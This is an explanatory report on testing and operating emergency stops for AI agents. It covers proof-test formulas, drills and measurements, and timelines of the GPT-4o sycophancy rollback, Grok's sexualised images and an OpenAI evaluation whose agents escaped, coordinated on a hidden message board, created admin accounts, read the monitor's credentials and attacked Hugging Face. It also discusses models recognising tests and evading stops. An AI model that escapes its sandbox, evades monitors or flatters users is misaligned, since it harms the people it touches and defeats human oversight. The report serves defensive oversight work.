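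Responders can check the stop themselves by trying an old key on each important tool and confirming that the tool rejects it. They should also watch the tools' own records for new actions until at least one full lease has passed and every scheduled job has reached its next run time. Otherwise, a weekly job could start again unnoticed six days later. The incident should count as ongoing until the verdict is "stopped".

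### Conditions for restarting

Before the second person approves a restart, the operator should be able to confirm that:

- the verdict is "stopped", and staff have settled every half-finished action or assigned it to someone
- engineers have found the fault and removed it, or disabled the capability that it affects
- staff have emptied or reviewed the old queues, since a restarted agent may otherwise pick up the harmful task where it left off
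- every agent will get new credentials, as happens automatically when an operator restarts an agent's isolated environment in NVIDIA's OpenShell software
- the stop control still works and covers the restarted system

The first restart should be small, perhaps one agent with read-only access. It should also run for a while, since a fault that occurs once in every 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100.

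### Stop controls in current agent products

Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop controls for 20 of the 30 products in their index. Four products could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms allowed customers only to stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A customer with one faulty agent among 50 would have to leave it running or stop the other 49 too. Two browser agents, from Browser Use and Perplexity, gave users little chance to step in until the task was finished.

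The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some have probably changed since. Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on public documents, so a product without a documented control may still have one. They also did not test whether the documented controls worked. Khan's results suggest that a stop button may end the visible loop while a tool is still completing its action, so the controls are worth testing. A buyer should ask the vendor what happens to sub-agents, scheduled jobs and credentials when somebody presses the button, and how long each takes to stop.

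### What an operator cannot stop

An operator cannot recall published weights or a stolen copy of a private model. The operator can still block its own accounts, tools and servers, but the model will keep working elsewhere.

A stop also doesn't reverse what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or completing a payment, and it can't reach some pending actions. If an outside service offers no way to list its pending jobs, block them or make them expire, Zhu and Wang show that no other evidence can establish that none remain there. Leases have a limit too, because anyone who steals the key that signs Deochake's heartbeats can keep producing valid ones until the operator sends every tool a replacement key, which requires a working network.

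The stop path is least certain to work against a capable system that tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The controls described here assume that the operator still controls the issuer, the tools and the network. An agent that took over any of these could defeat part of the stop path, which is a good reason to put them on separate systems with separate administrators.

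An emergency stop can cancel more actions if operators delay them. If a bank holds its agent's payments to new recipients for ten minutes before sending them, a stop within that time can cancel them all. The delay is somewhat inconvenient for customers, but it gives responders time to act before the money has gone.

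## Testing the stop before it is needed

An emergency stop is almost never used, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody needs it. Users complain within minutes if a chatbot stops answering, but not if its stop command no longer reaches one of the servers. Facebook (2021) described a similar hidden fault in another safety device, a tool for blocking dangerous maintenance commands. In October 2021, a bug in the tool let through a command that was meant to check the network's capacity but disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from the internet.

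### How often to test

Safety engineers have a simple formula for devices like this. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of hidden faults a year, and *T* the number of years between **proof tests**, the periodic tests that reveal such faults. Then

average chance of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If faults appear at rate λ and the device is tested at intervals of *T*, about λ*T* faults appear in each interval. On average, a fault appears halfway through the interval and stays hidden until the next test, so the device is out of order for about λ*T*/2 of the time. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, shows that this fraction is also the average chance that the device fails when somebody needs it.

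Suppose a stop develops an average of 0.2 hidden faults a year, or one every five years. Yearly tests leave a 10% chance that the stop will fail when needed (0.2 × 1 / 2), and monthly tests leave about 0.8%. The international standard for safety systems in chemical plants has four bands of reliability, and even the lowest requires a chance of failure below 10%. Monthly tests would put this stop in the second-lowest band.

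Only about one in 60 of those monthly tests would find a fault. The chance of failure stays low only while the tests continue, but a manager who sees four years of clean results may decide that testing is a waste of time.

A stop path also has several parts that must all work, so their chances of failure roughly add up. If a complete stop needs six parts and each has a 0.8% chance of failing, the stop has about a 5% chance of failing.

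The formula rests on four assumptions:

- **Faults appear at a steady rate.** This suits valves better than software, where a fault often arrives with a change, such as a new tool that nobody connected to the stop list. Operators should therefore also test after every significant change.
- **The test finds every hidden fault and creates no new ones.** For this to hold, the conditions of the test have to match those of a real emergency.
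- **Staff repair each fault at once.** If a repair takes a month and the agents keep running, they have no working stop for that month.
- **λ*T* is small.** For yearly tests in the example, the exact answer is 9.4%.

The fault rate of 0.2 is invented, because no operator appears to have published one for an AI stop. An operator can estimate its own rate from its test records. For example, two faults in four years of testing would suggest a rate of about 0.5 a year, though that estimate would be very uncertain.

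### When a test finds only some faults

Rausand and Lundteigen say in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that the assumptions of a perfect test are unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough to use. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) argue in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming perfect detection is too optimistic for many plants, because engineers often can't safely create the dangerous condition that the device has to detect.

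If routine tests find a share *C* of the faults, and only a fuller test every *F* years finds the rest, the formula becomes

*C*·λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)·λ*F*/2

| Tests, with 0.2 faults a year | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Yearly, finding every fault | 10% |
| Monthly, finding every fault | 0.8% |
| Monthly, finding 70%, with a full test every year | 3.6% |
| Monthly, finding 70%, with a full test every three years | 9.6% |

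An operator that runs the easy test every month and the full test every three years is hardly better off than one that runs only a full test each year. Running the easy test more often helps much less than improving it. With a full test every year, running the easy test weekly instead of monthly lowers the chance of failure from 3.6% to 3.1%, while a monthly test that finds 90% of faults lowers it to 1.8%.

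### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its software kept trading while staff tried to find out what was wrong. This timeline follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

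| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a trading function called Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers. |
| 2005 | Engineers move the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They don't retest Power Peg. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the eighth. Nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
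| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The new code uses a setting that once switched on Power Peg, so the eighth server starts the old function, which sends orders without counting them. |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff search for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too. |

Knight's software turned the 212 customer orders that triggered the fault into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

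Knight could have learned of the problem from the emails an hour and a half before the first bad trade, but nobody had designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the software didn't enforce it and the monitoring screen didn't show it. Knight had no procedure for halting the system that sent the orders, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. One of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies, so the firm knew how to build them.

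Removing the newest code is usually a sensible first step when a fault appears right after a change. At Knight it failed because the older version was more dangerous than the new one. A rollback therefore needs its own test, and it is safer to halt the system before rolling back.

Knight had no adequate kill switch to test, although it is often cited in arguments for testing them. The firm had reviewed its controls the year before, mainly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked, a method that could not reveal a missing one. An operator that tests only the stops it already has may make the same mistake. Asking the night shift to take the order system off the market within two minutes would probably have exposed the gap at Knight.

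An emergency stop that has worked on one type of AI agent may fail on another. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had a similar failure on 5 December 2025, when its engineers used a kill switch to turn off some test rules in a security filter. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on this type of rule. A bug that had gone unnoticed for years then made servers return errors. According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

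### Five kinds of test

No single test is both cheap and realistic, so operators need several.

| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Missing authority, thresholds and contacts | Whether any control works |
| Component test | A fault in one part | Faults between parts |
| Full stop in a copy of the system | Parts that don't work together | Differences between the copy and the real system |
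| Live stop of a small share of traffic | Faults in the real system | Faults in the rest of it, or under full load |
| Unannounced drill | Slow alerts, absent staff and forgotten procedures | Conditions too dangerous to create |

In a discussion exercise, participants receive a scenario and describe what they would do. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies took part in the first US government exercise on AI security, a four-hour session in June 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since held a second, as its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records. CISA did not disclose the first exercise's scenario, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), so outsiders can learn little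 from it.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Participants in a US exercise about a robot insurgency likewise wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). These findings concern governments, but an operator's night shift could lose time in the same way.

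A component test checks one part of the stop path. Staff might try an expired key on a payment tool, or block the flag service and watch what the agents do. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026), a personal blog post with sample code, shows why such tests are useful. In the first experiment, the agent reads a stop flag before every step but carries on if the flag is missing, so a misspelt flag name would disable the stop without any error message. The sample also keeps the flag in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. A five-minute test would show that changing the variable from another window doesn't affect an agent that is already running. Hemingway recommends a shared database or flag service for real use.

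Testing a full stop in a copy of the system lets staff try things that would be reckless with real customers, such as killing every agent in the middle of a payment. The copy should include a simple program that ignores the stop flag, retries rejected actions and starts sub-agents. Tests in a copy can still miss problems because copies differ from the real system. For example, a copy with five new agents won't contain a scheduled job that somebody set up two years ago and forgot.

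A live stop of a small share of traffic resembles a test engineers use on safety valves. Closing a valve completely would often mean shutting down the plant, so they close it by perhaps 15% and open it again. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this shows whether the valve is stuck without disturbing production. It can't show whether the valve would close completely. Similarly, stopping 20 agents doesn't show that the controls can handle 200 at once. The sample may also miss the faulty agents. If four of 200 agents can't be stopped, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of containing none of them. Testing a different 20 each month would cover the whole fleet in ten months.

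In an unannounced drill, the people who have to respond don't know when it will start. Google has run a programme of planned failures since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. For several days a year, staff break live systems on purpose and keep some of the company's experts and leaders from helping. *Weathering the Unexpected* lists some of the problems they found:

- In the first exercise, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right phone call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.
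- In a simulated earthquake, Google disconnected its headquarters. Offices elsewhere had to take over the alerts, but the system for redirecting them was itself affected.
- The only people who could approve certain requests were at headquarters, as were the only people who could appoint other approvers.
- A data centre needed diesel for its generators, and nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

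Most of these failures involved people and procedures, so testing the software alone would have missed them. An AI operator handling an incident in the middle of the night could easily have the same problems.

It makes sense to start with tests that need few resources, as Google did. After its outages, Cloudflare built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, first tried them in small teams, and then held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

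### What to measure

A drill is most useful if someone records the times. The organiser creates the first signal and so knows exactly when it appeared, which investigators of a real incident often have to guess.

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection time | From the first signal until an alert reaches someone who can act |
| Decision time | From the alert until someone orders the stop |
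| Shutdown time | From the order until someone has verified that the system's effects have ended |
| Time to stop | The sum of the three times above |
| Remaining activity | Actions that take effect after the order |
| False stops | Stops in normal operation that turn out to have been unnecessary |
| Time to restart | From the verified stop until normal service returns |

Timing each step of a stop separately shows where an operator can save the most time. In Cloudflare's outage, alerts arrived three minutes after the faulty change. Engineers needed another 21 minutes to reverse it. The reversal then reached every server in one minute, so a faster network would have saved less than a minute.

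During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, engineers responded within two minutes and found the cause within ten, but their "red button" for switching off the faulty part was not ready until about 25 minutes after the start. It took until minute 40 to reach every region, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. A button prepared in advance might have saved around 15 minutes. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but the part that failed never ran during the release because it needed a policy change to trigger it, according to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025).

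Time to restart belongs on the list because a sudden return to service can cause a second failure. When Google's servers restarted in one large region, they overloaded a database by all calling on it at once, according to the report quoted by Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*. Facebook faced a similar danger in 2021, when power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged equipment or crashed services again. Its engineers brought services back gradually, as they had practised in drills that took whole regions offline. They credit those drills for the smooth restart, although they had never practised losing the entire network.

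The operator should record shutdown time and remaining activity for the worst agent, not the average. If 199 agents stop in a minute and one continues for an hour, the average is only about 1.3 minutes, but the time to stop is at least an hour. Measuring false stops requires a longer record than a drill provides. The operator should report them alongside detection time, because a more sensitive alarm usually detects problems faster but causes more false stops.

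### A one-page test plan

Suppose a bank runs 200 payment agents with 60-second leases. As in the earlier examples, a fault in all of them would cause $400,000 of harm an hour. The bank can accept a loss of $100,000 from one incident, so it has 15 minutes to stop the agents. It allows three minutes for detection, ten for the decision and two for the shutdown.

| Test | How often | What staff do | Pass mark |
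|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Every three months | The on-call team works through a new scenario | Within five minutes, the team names someone on shift who may order the stop and opens the controls |
| Component test | Daily, and after every change | Software tries an expired key on every tool and compares the list of agents with the network's records | Every tool rejects the key, and no agent is missing from the list |
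| Full stop in a copy | Monthly | Staff stop every agent, including one built to ignore the flag | No new action after 65 seconds, which allows five seconds for clock differences |
| Live stop | Monthly | Staff stop 20 agents at a quiet hour, a different 20 each time | The same, and no customer's payment is lost or repeated |
| Unannounced drill | Twice a year, at random times | An organiser creates a harmless fault in 20 agents | Time to stop of 15 minutes or less, and time to restart of an hour or less |

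During the unannounced drill, a responder who thinks the fault is real may stop all 200 agents. The bank therefore puts its control panel into a drill mode, which looks normal but applies the stop to only 20 agents. If a real incident began during the drill, the stop would leave the other 180 running. The organiser must be able to turn off drill mode with one action, and the mode should switch itself off after an hour.

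Here is an invented result. At 3:00 a.m. the organiser makes 20 agents send duplicate $1 payments to an account that the bank owns.

| Measurement | Pass mark | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | Fail |
| Decision time | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | Pass |
| Shutdown time | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | Fail |
| Time to stop | 15 minutes | 31 minutes | Fail |
| New actions more than 65 seconds after the order | 0 | 36 | Fail |
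| False stops in the past month | At most 2 | 1 | Pass |
| Time to restart | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | Pass |

Eighteen agents had stopped by 3:14. The other two had started sub-agents that held old one-hour keys and kept making payments until 3:29. The responder confirmed at 3:31 that everything had stopped.

If all 200 agents had been faulty and had behaved like these 20, the loss would have been about $93,000 in the first 14 minutes. The remaining tenth of the fleet would have added $10,000 over the next 15, for a total of about $103,000. Deciding two minutes sooner would have saved $13,000, more than stopping that last tenth on time. The old keys are still the more serious fault, because a thief could have used them for up to an hour.

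The bank should replace the old keys, add a daily check for any key that lasts longer than 60 seconds, and repeat the drill within a week. Until the bank passes the drill, it should block payments to new recipients by any agent that can still use an old key. Two of the 20 agents sampled failed, so the share of all the bank's agents with the fault could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

A clean result would need similar caution, because drills are much better at finding faults to repair than at proving that none are left. If a stop passes 12 drills in a row, the bank can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 22% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 5%).

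### Whether live tests do more harm than good

Live tests sometimes cause the damage they are meant to prevent. Google's drills have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's desks was still using the test data when trading began on Monday, which cost the firm almost $7.5 million. Shutting down and restarting a chemical plant also carries some risk.

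But a drill exposes faults at a time the operator chose, with the right people ready to reverse them. Google has experts from several teams review each test, requires a plan for undoing it, and has a central team monitor it. If a service's owners already know it will fail, they can skip the test, but the service counts as having failed. Knight's loss suggests also deleting test data, or making it expire, before normal work resumes.

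Testing often costs little compared with what it saves. Suppose the bank needs its stop once a year, and a failed stop lets the agents run for five more hours and costs $2 million. If the bank adds monthly tests that find 70% of faults to its yearly full test, the chance of failure falls from 10% to 3.6%, which saves about $128,000 a year on average. The 11 extra tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about $11,700. A test that stops a tenth of the agents for half an hour would cost about $1,000 plus staff time, based on the bank's earlier rate of $20,000 an hour for the whole fleet.

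In a hospital, the risk of a live test can outweigh its benefit, because even a short stop might injure someone. The supplier can test the full stop on a copy of the system and limit live tests to times when extra nurses are on shift. If nobody is willing to stop the service for five minutes with everyone prepared, the service has no safe state, and an unplanned stop would be far more dangerous.

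### Whether rehearsed drills flatter the result

Staff who know that a drill starts at 10 a.m. on Tuesday will be at their desks with the instructions open, so their decision time is weak evidence of how quickly they would decide on a Sunday night. An operator can reduce this effect by choosing drill times at random, changing the scenario, leaving out the people who built the stop, and having someone outside the team time the drill. The operator should also record the results of announced and unannounced drills separately.

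Announced drills are still useful for finding technical faults, since even a test everyone expects will reveal that an old key still works. They also give people practice, which Facebook's experience suggests can help even in an emergency nobody has rehearsed. However, this evidence comes from companies describing their own programmes, and none compared similar teams with and without drills.

Even in an unannounced drill, responders who suspect a test may not worry about the consequences of a mistaken stop, so the drill may not reproduce the hardest part of a real decision. Frequent drills could make this worse by leading staff to assume that every alarm is a test. Twice a year is probably rare enough to avoid this, and staff should treat every alarm as real until the organiser says otherwise.

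### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise a test and stop when told to, then behave differently in a real emergency. Biyani and colleagues examined how recognisable their shutdown tests were as evaluations, and they based the scenarios on interruptions in real deployments. Live drills also help, because the agents are doing real work with real data. None of this can guarantee that a model won't notice it is being tested.

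It is better to test a stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation. A payment tool that rejects expired keys will do so whether or not the model has recognised the test. The program built to ignore stop commands is useful for testing such a stop because it behaves the same way in a test as in a real incident.

This answer covers only the routes the testers thought of. A capable model could behave well in every drill and use the time between them to find a key that isn't on anybody's list. An operator can look for such routes by paying a separate team, with its own AI agents, to try to keep an agent running after a stop. Even if the team fails, a more capable system might find a way round the stop.

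## Three AI incidents timed from first signal to stop

Real incidents are better evidence than drills of how long companies take to decide to stop a system, because staff in a drill don't have to answer for a mistaken stop. Three incidents are documented well enough to time, mostly to the nearest day.

In the timelines below, the first signal is the earliest known sign that someone at the company could have acted on. Detection is when someone there recognised a problem. The severity ratings use the model scale for operators, where level 5 is the worst.

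### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates but no exact hours.

| Stage | When | What happened |
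|---|---|---|
| First signal | Before launch, date not public | Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 April | OpenAI rolled out the update |
| Detection | By Sunday 27 April | Staff concluded that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Decision | Sunday or Monday, hour not public | OpenAI chose a quick fix and then a full rollback |
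| First restriction | Late on Sunday night | Staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
| Full stop | About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback, which began on Monday, took around 24 hours |
| Confirmation | By Friday 2 May | OpenAI announced that GPT-4o traffic was using the earlier version |

The episode took about five days from the start of the rollout, and OpenAI needed roughly three of them to notice the problem. Its automatic tests had looked good, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. A small trial had also gone well because the users in it liked the new model. A slower rollout might not have helped much, since user satisfaction is a poor way to detect a fault that users like. OpenAI suspects that training the model on users' thumbs-up ratings helped cause the problem.

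If we count from the testers' doubts instead, the main delay was in deciding. OpenAI weighed those doubts against the good test results and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems it can't measure precisely, even when the other results look good.

Changing the system prompt first was sensible because staff could do it within hours while they prepared the slower rollback. OpenAI says the change was meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurements of whether it did. The rollback took a day because staff wanted to keep the service stable. An operator that keeps the previous version ready and practises switching to it could probably roll back faster.

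Nobody has published a count of people harmed, so actual harm is "unknown". The potential harm was at least level 3, which requires only one user to need emergency help after a conversation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If the share was the same in April 2025, about 350,000 users would have shown such signs each week. The model scale adds a level when the operator can't stop the harm within an hour, which makes this a level 4 incident.

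### Sexualised images of real people from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can post images directly on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January.

| Stage | When | What happened |
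|---|---|---|
| First signal | Last week of December 2025 | The images appeared in public posts on X |
| Detection | By 2 January 2026 | An xAI employee wrote on X that the team was looking into tighter safeguards |
| Decision | Not public | |
| First restriction | 9 January | X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok in public posts |
| Second restriction | 14 January | X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, for any user |
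| Full stop | None by the end of January | Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the second restriction still got sexualised images for most of their requests |
| Confirmation | None | |

The problem was easy to notice because anyone could see the images. xAI does not appear to have published an account of its internal decisions, so outsiders can't separate the time it spent deciding from the time it spent on technical work. But on 9 January X cut off image requests from most of its users at once, which suggests that it could have cut off all of them. If so, deciding took up most of the week before the first restriction. At the rate Oh measured, a week's output would be about 1.1 million images (6,700 × 24 × 7), though the rate was probably different on other days.

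The first restriction let fewer people make the images in public posts, but subscribers still could, and it did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, so some users lost it completely before X restricted the harmful capability for everyone. X could have switched off all editing of photographs of people on the first day. This would have annoyed users with harmless requests but probably endangered no one.

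Grok's sexualised images included children, and a single sexual image of a child puts an incident at level 4. The incident may have reached level 5, which requires 100,000 people harmed by a sexual image. At the peak rate, Grok would produce about 160,800 sexualised images in another 24 hours, and the incident would cross that threshold if they showed at least 100,000 different identifiable people. Nobody has published a count of the people shown, and many images may have shown the same people.

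### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another company's live platform for sharing AI models. Although the system under test had no customers, the harm to Hugging Face counts as an AI incident because the OECD's definition covers harm from developing an AI system as well as from using one.

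Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. All are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Stage | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| First alert to responders | 27 June | They traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue |
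| First restriction | 5 July | Staff took a compromised internal server offline |
| Restart | 7 July | Security evaluations resumed |
| Harm to Hugging Face begins | 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtained data from its live systems |
| Hugging Face ends the attack | By 13 July, 14:14 | Its security team cut off network access |
| OpenAI's next alert | 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
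| Decision to stop | 19 July, time not public | |
| Stop begins | 19 July, 17:37 | Responders started ending the active ExploitGym runs |
| Evaluation blocked | 20 July | Nobody at OpenAI could start a new ExploitGym run |
| Full stop | 29 July | Staff shut down the last known version from the main model's family |
| Outside confirmation of the stop | Not public | |

### Two weeks of warnings before the breach

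By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked the suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and could see that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. Responders then found that somebody had created an unauthorised user and gained administrator privileges.

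The response on 5 July was a stop, but its scope was narrow. Staff took the server offline, saved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the weaknesses they knew about and, two days later, resumed the evaluations with agents that were still looking for new ones. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

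This limits what a faster stop in June could have achieved. If OpenAI had ended the run on 27 June and restarted it two days later under the same conditions, the agents might well have broken into Hugging Face anyway. It would probably have helped more if OpenAI had investigated, before any restart, why the agents were passing messages.

The model scale might have failed on 27 June too. Nobody outside OpenAI had come to harm, and responders might not have been able to trace any serious harm within 24 hours. The suggested pre-harm triggers include working credentials leaving the operator's control, but the agents' new credentials were still inside OpenAI's network. The scale therefore also needs a trigger for an agent gaining access nobody gave it. OpenAI is developing similar triggers for attempts to get past a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents. It also plans to specify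 who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

No hospital or bank depended on the evaluation, so stopping it by mistake would mainly have wasted researchers' time and computing time. The stopping rule for uncertain alarms justifies a stop when a mistaken one would do this little harm, even if the alarm is probably false.

### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, but gives no exact detection time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had raised their priority enough for staff to connect them. Attack activity peaked on a Saturday. Hugging Face has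 since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

The harm lasted at most 57 hours and 36 minutes, from the first confirmed loss of data to the last recorded action. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, beginning on 9 July with preparations outside the company's systems, according to the summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the evaluation. They also took internal credentials and source code, so Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

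OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned different activity, aimed at OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible (see also Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

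In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on 19 July, but a reader could easily take this to mean OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's alert came almost six days after that attack ended.

### Five and a half hours, then ten days

On 19 July, responders began the stop 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Before that, 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. A rule OpenAI later adopted would have required staff to pause the run by about 12:33 if they couldn't dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. That deadline was more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

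Responders still had to clean up after the runs ended. An administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48 still existed more than seven hours after the stop began. In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

Shutting down the model took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using its family of models was off. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model and others derived from it, and on 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated the model. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. The shutdown was thus completed six days after staff had reported it, apparently because the list of running models was incomplete.

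OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the system reads the agents' written reasoning, and many agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Staff had also received the 27 June alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

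The incident rates level 4, because working credentials had left both companies' control. The full cost to Hugging Face is not public.

### METR's investigation and California's lawsuit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 records of individual runs. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI and Hugging Face emphasise the search for answers.

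METR found that many agents stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before the last recorded action, but the investigators could not find out why. The number of actions Hugging Face recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Some of this decline may have come from runs ending by themselves rather than from Hugging Face's response.

METR's investigation can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own response, because OpenAI's detection and repairs were outside its scope and METR did not see the company's technical report before publication. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and said that, except where noted, the remaining redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, but no outside body has published a minute-by-minute check of the stop.

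California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the unfair-competition law.

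An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's timeline supports the narrower claim that staff saw warnings and let the evaluation continue. It is less clear that those warnings made an attack on another company foreseeable, although in May OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

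The incident also prompted bills in Congress on emergency shutdowns.

### Where the time went

The table gives two timings for the Hugging Face intrusion because the result depends on which signal counts as the first. "Deciding" includes time spent investigating and any technical work before the first restriction, since none of the companies has published separate times for these.

| Incident | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out the stop | Severity |
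|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the start of the rollout | About three days | Less than a day | About a day | 4 |
| Grok, from the first public images | About a week at most | A week to the first restriction, 12 days to the second | Unfinished at the end of January | 4, possibly 5 |
| Hugging Face, from the breach on 11 July | 8 days and 7 hours | 5 hours and 34 minutes | About ten days | 4 |
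| Hugging Face, from the alert on 27 June | Less than a day | 22 days, with a partial stop from 5 to 7 July | About ten days | 4 |

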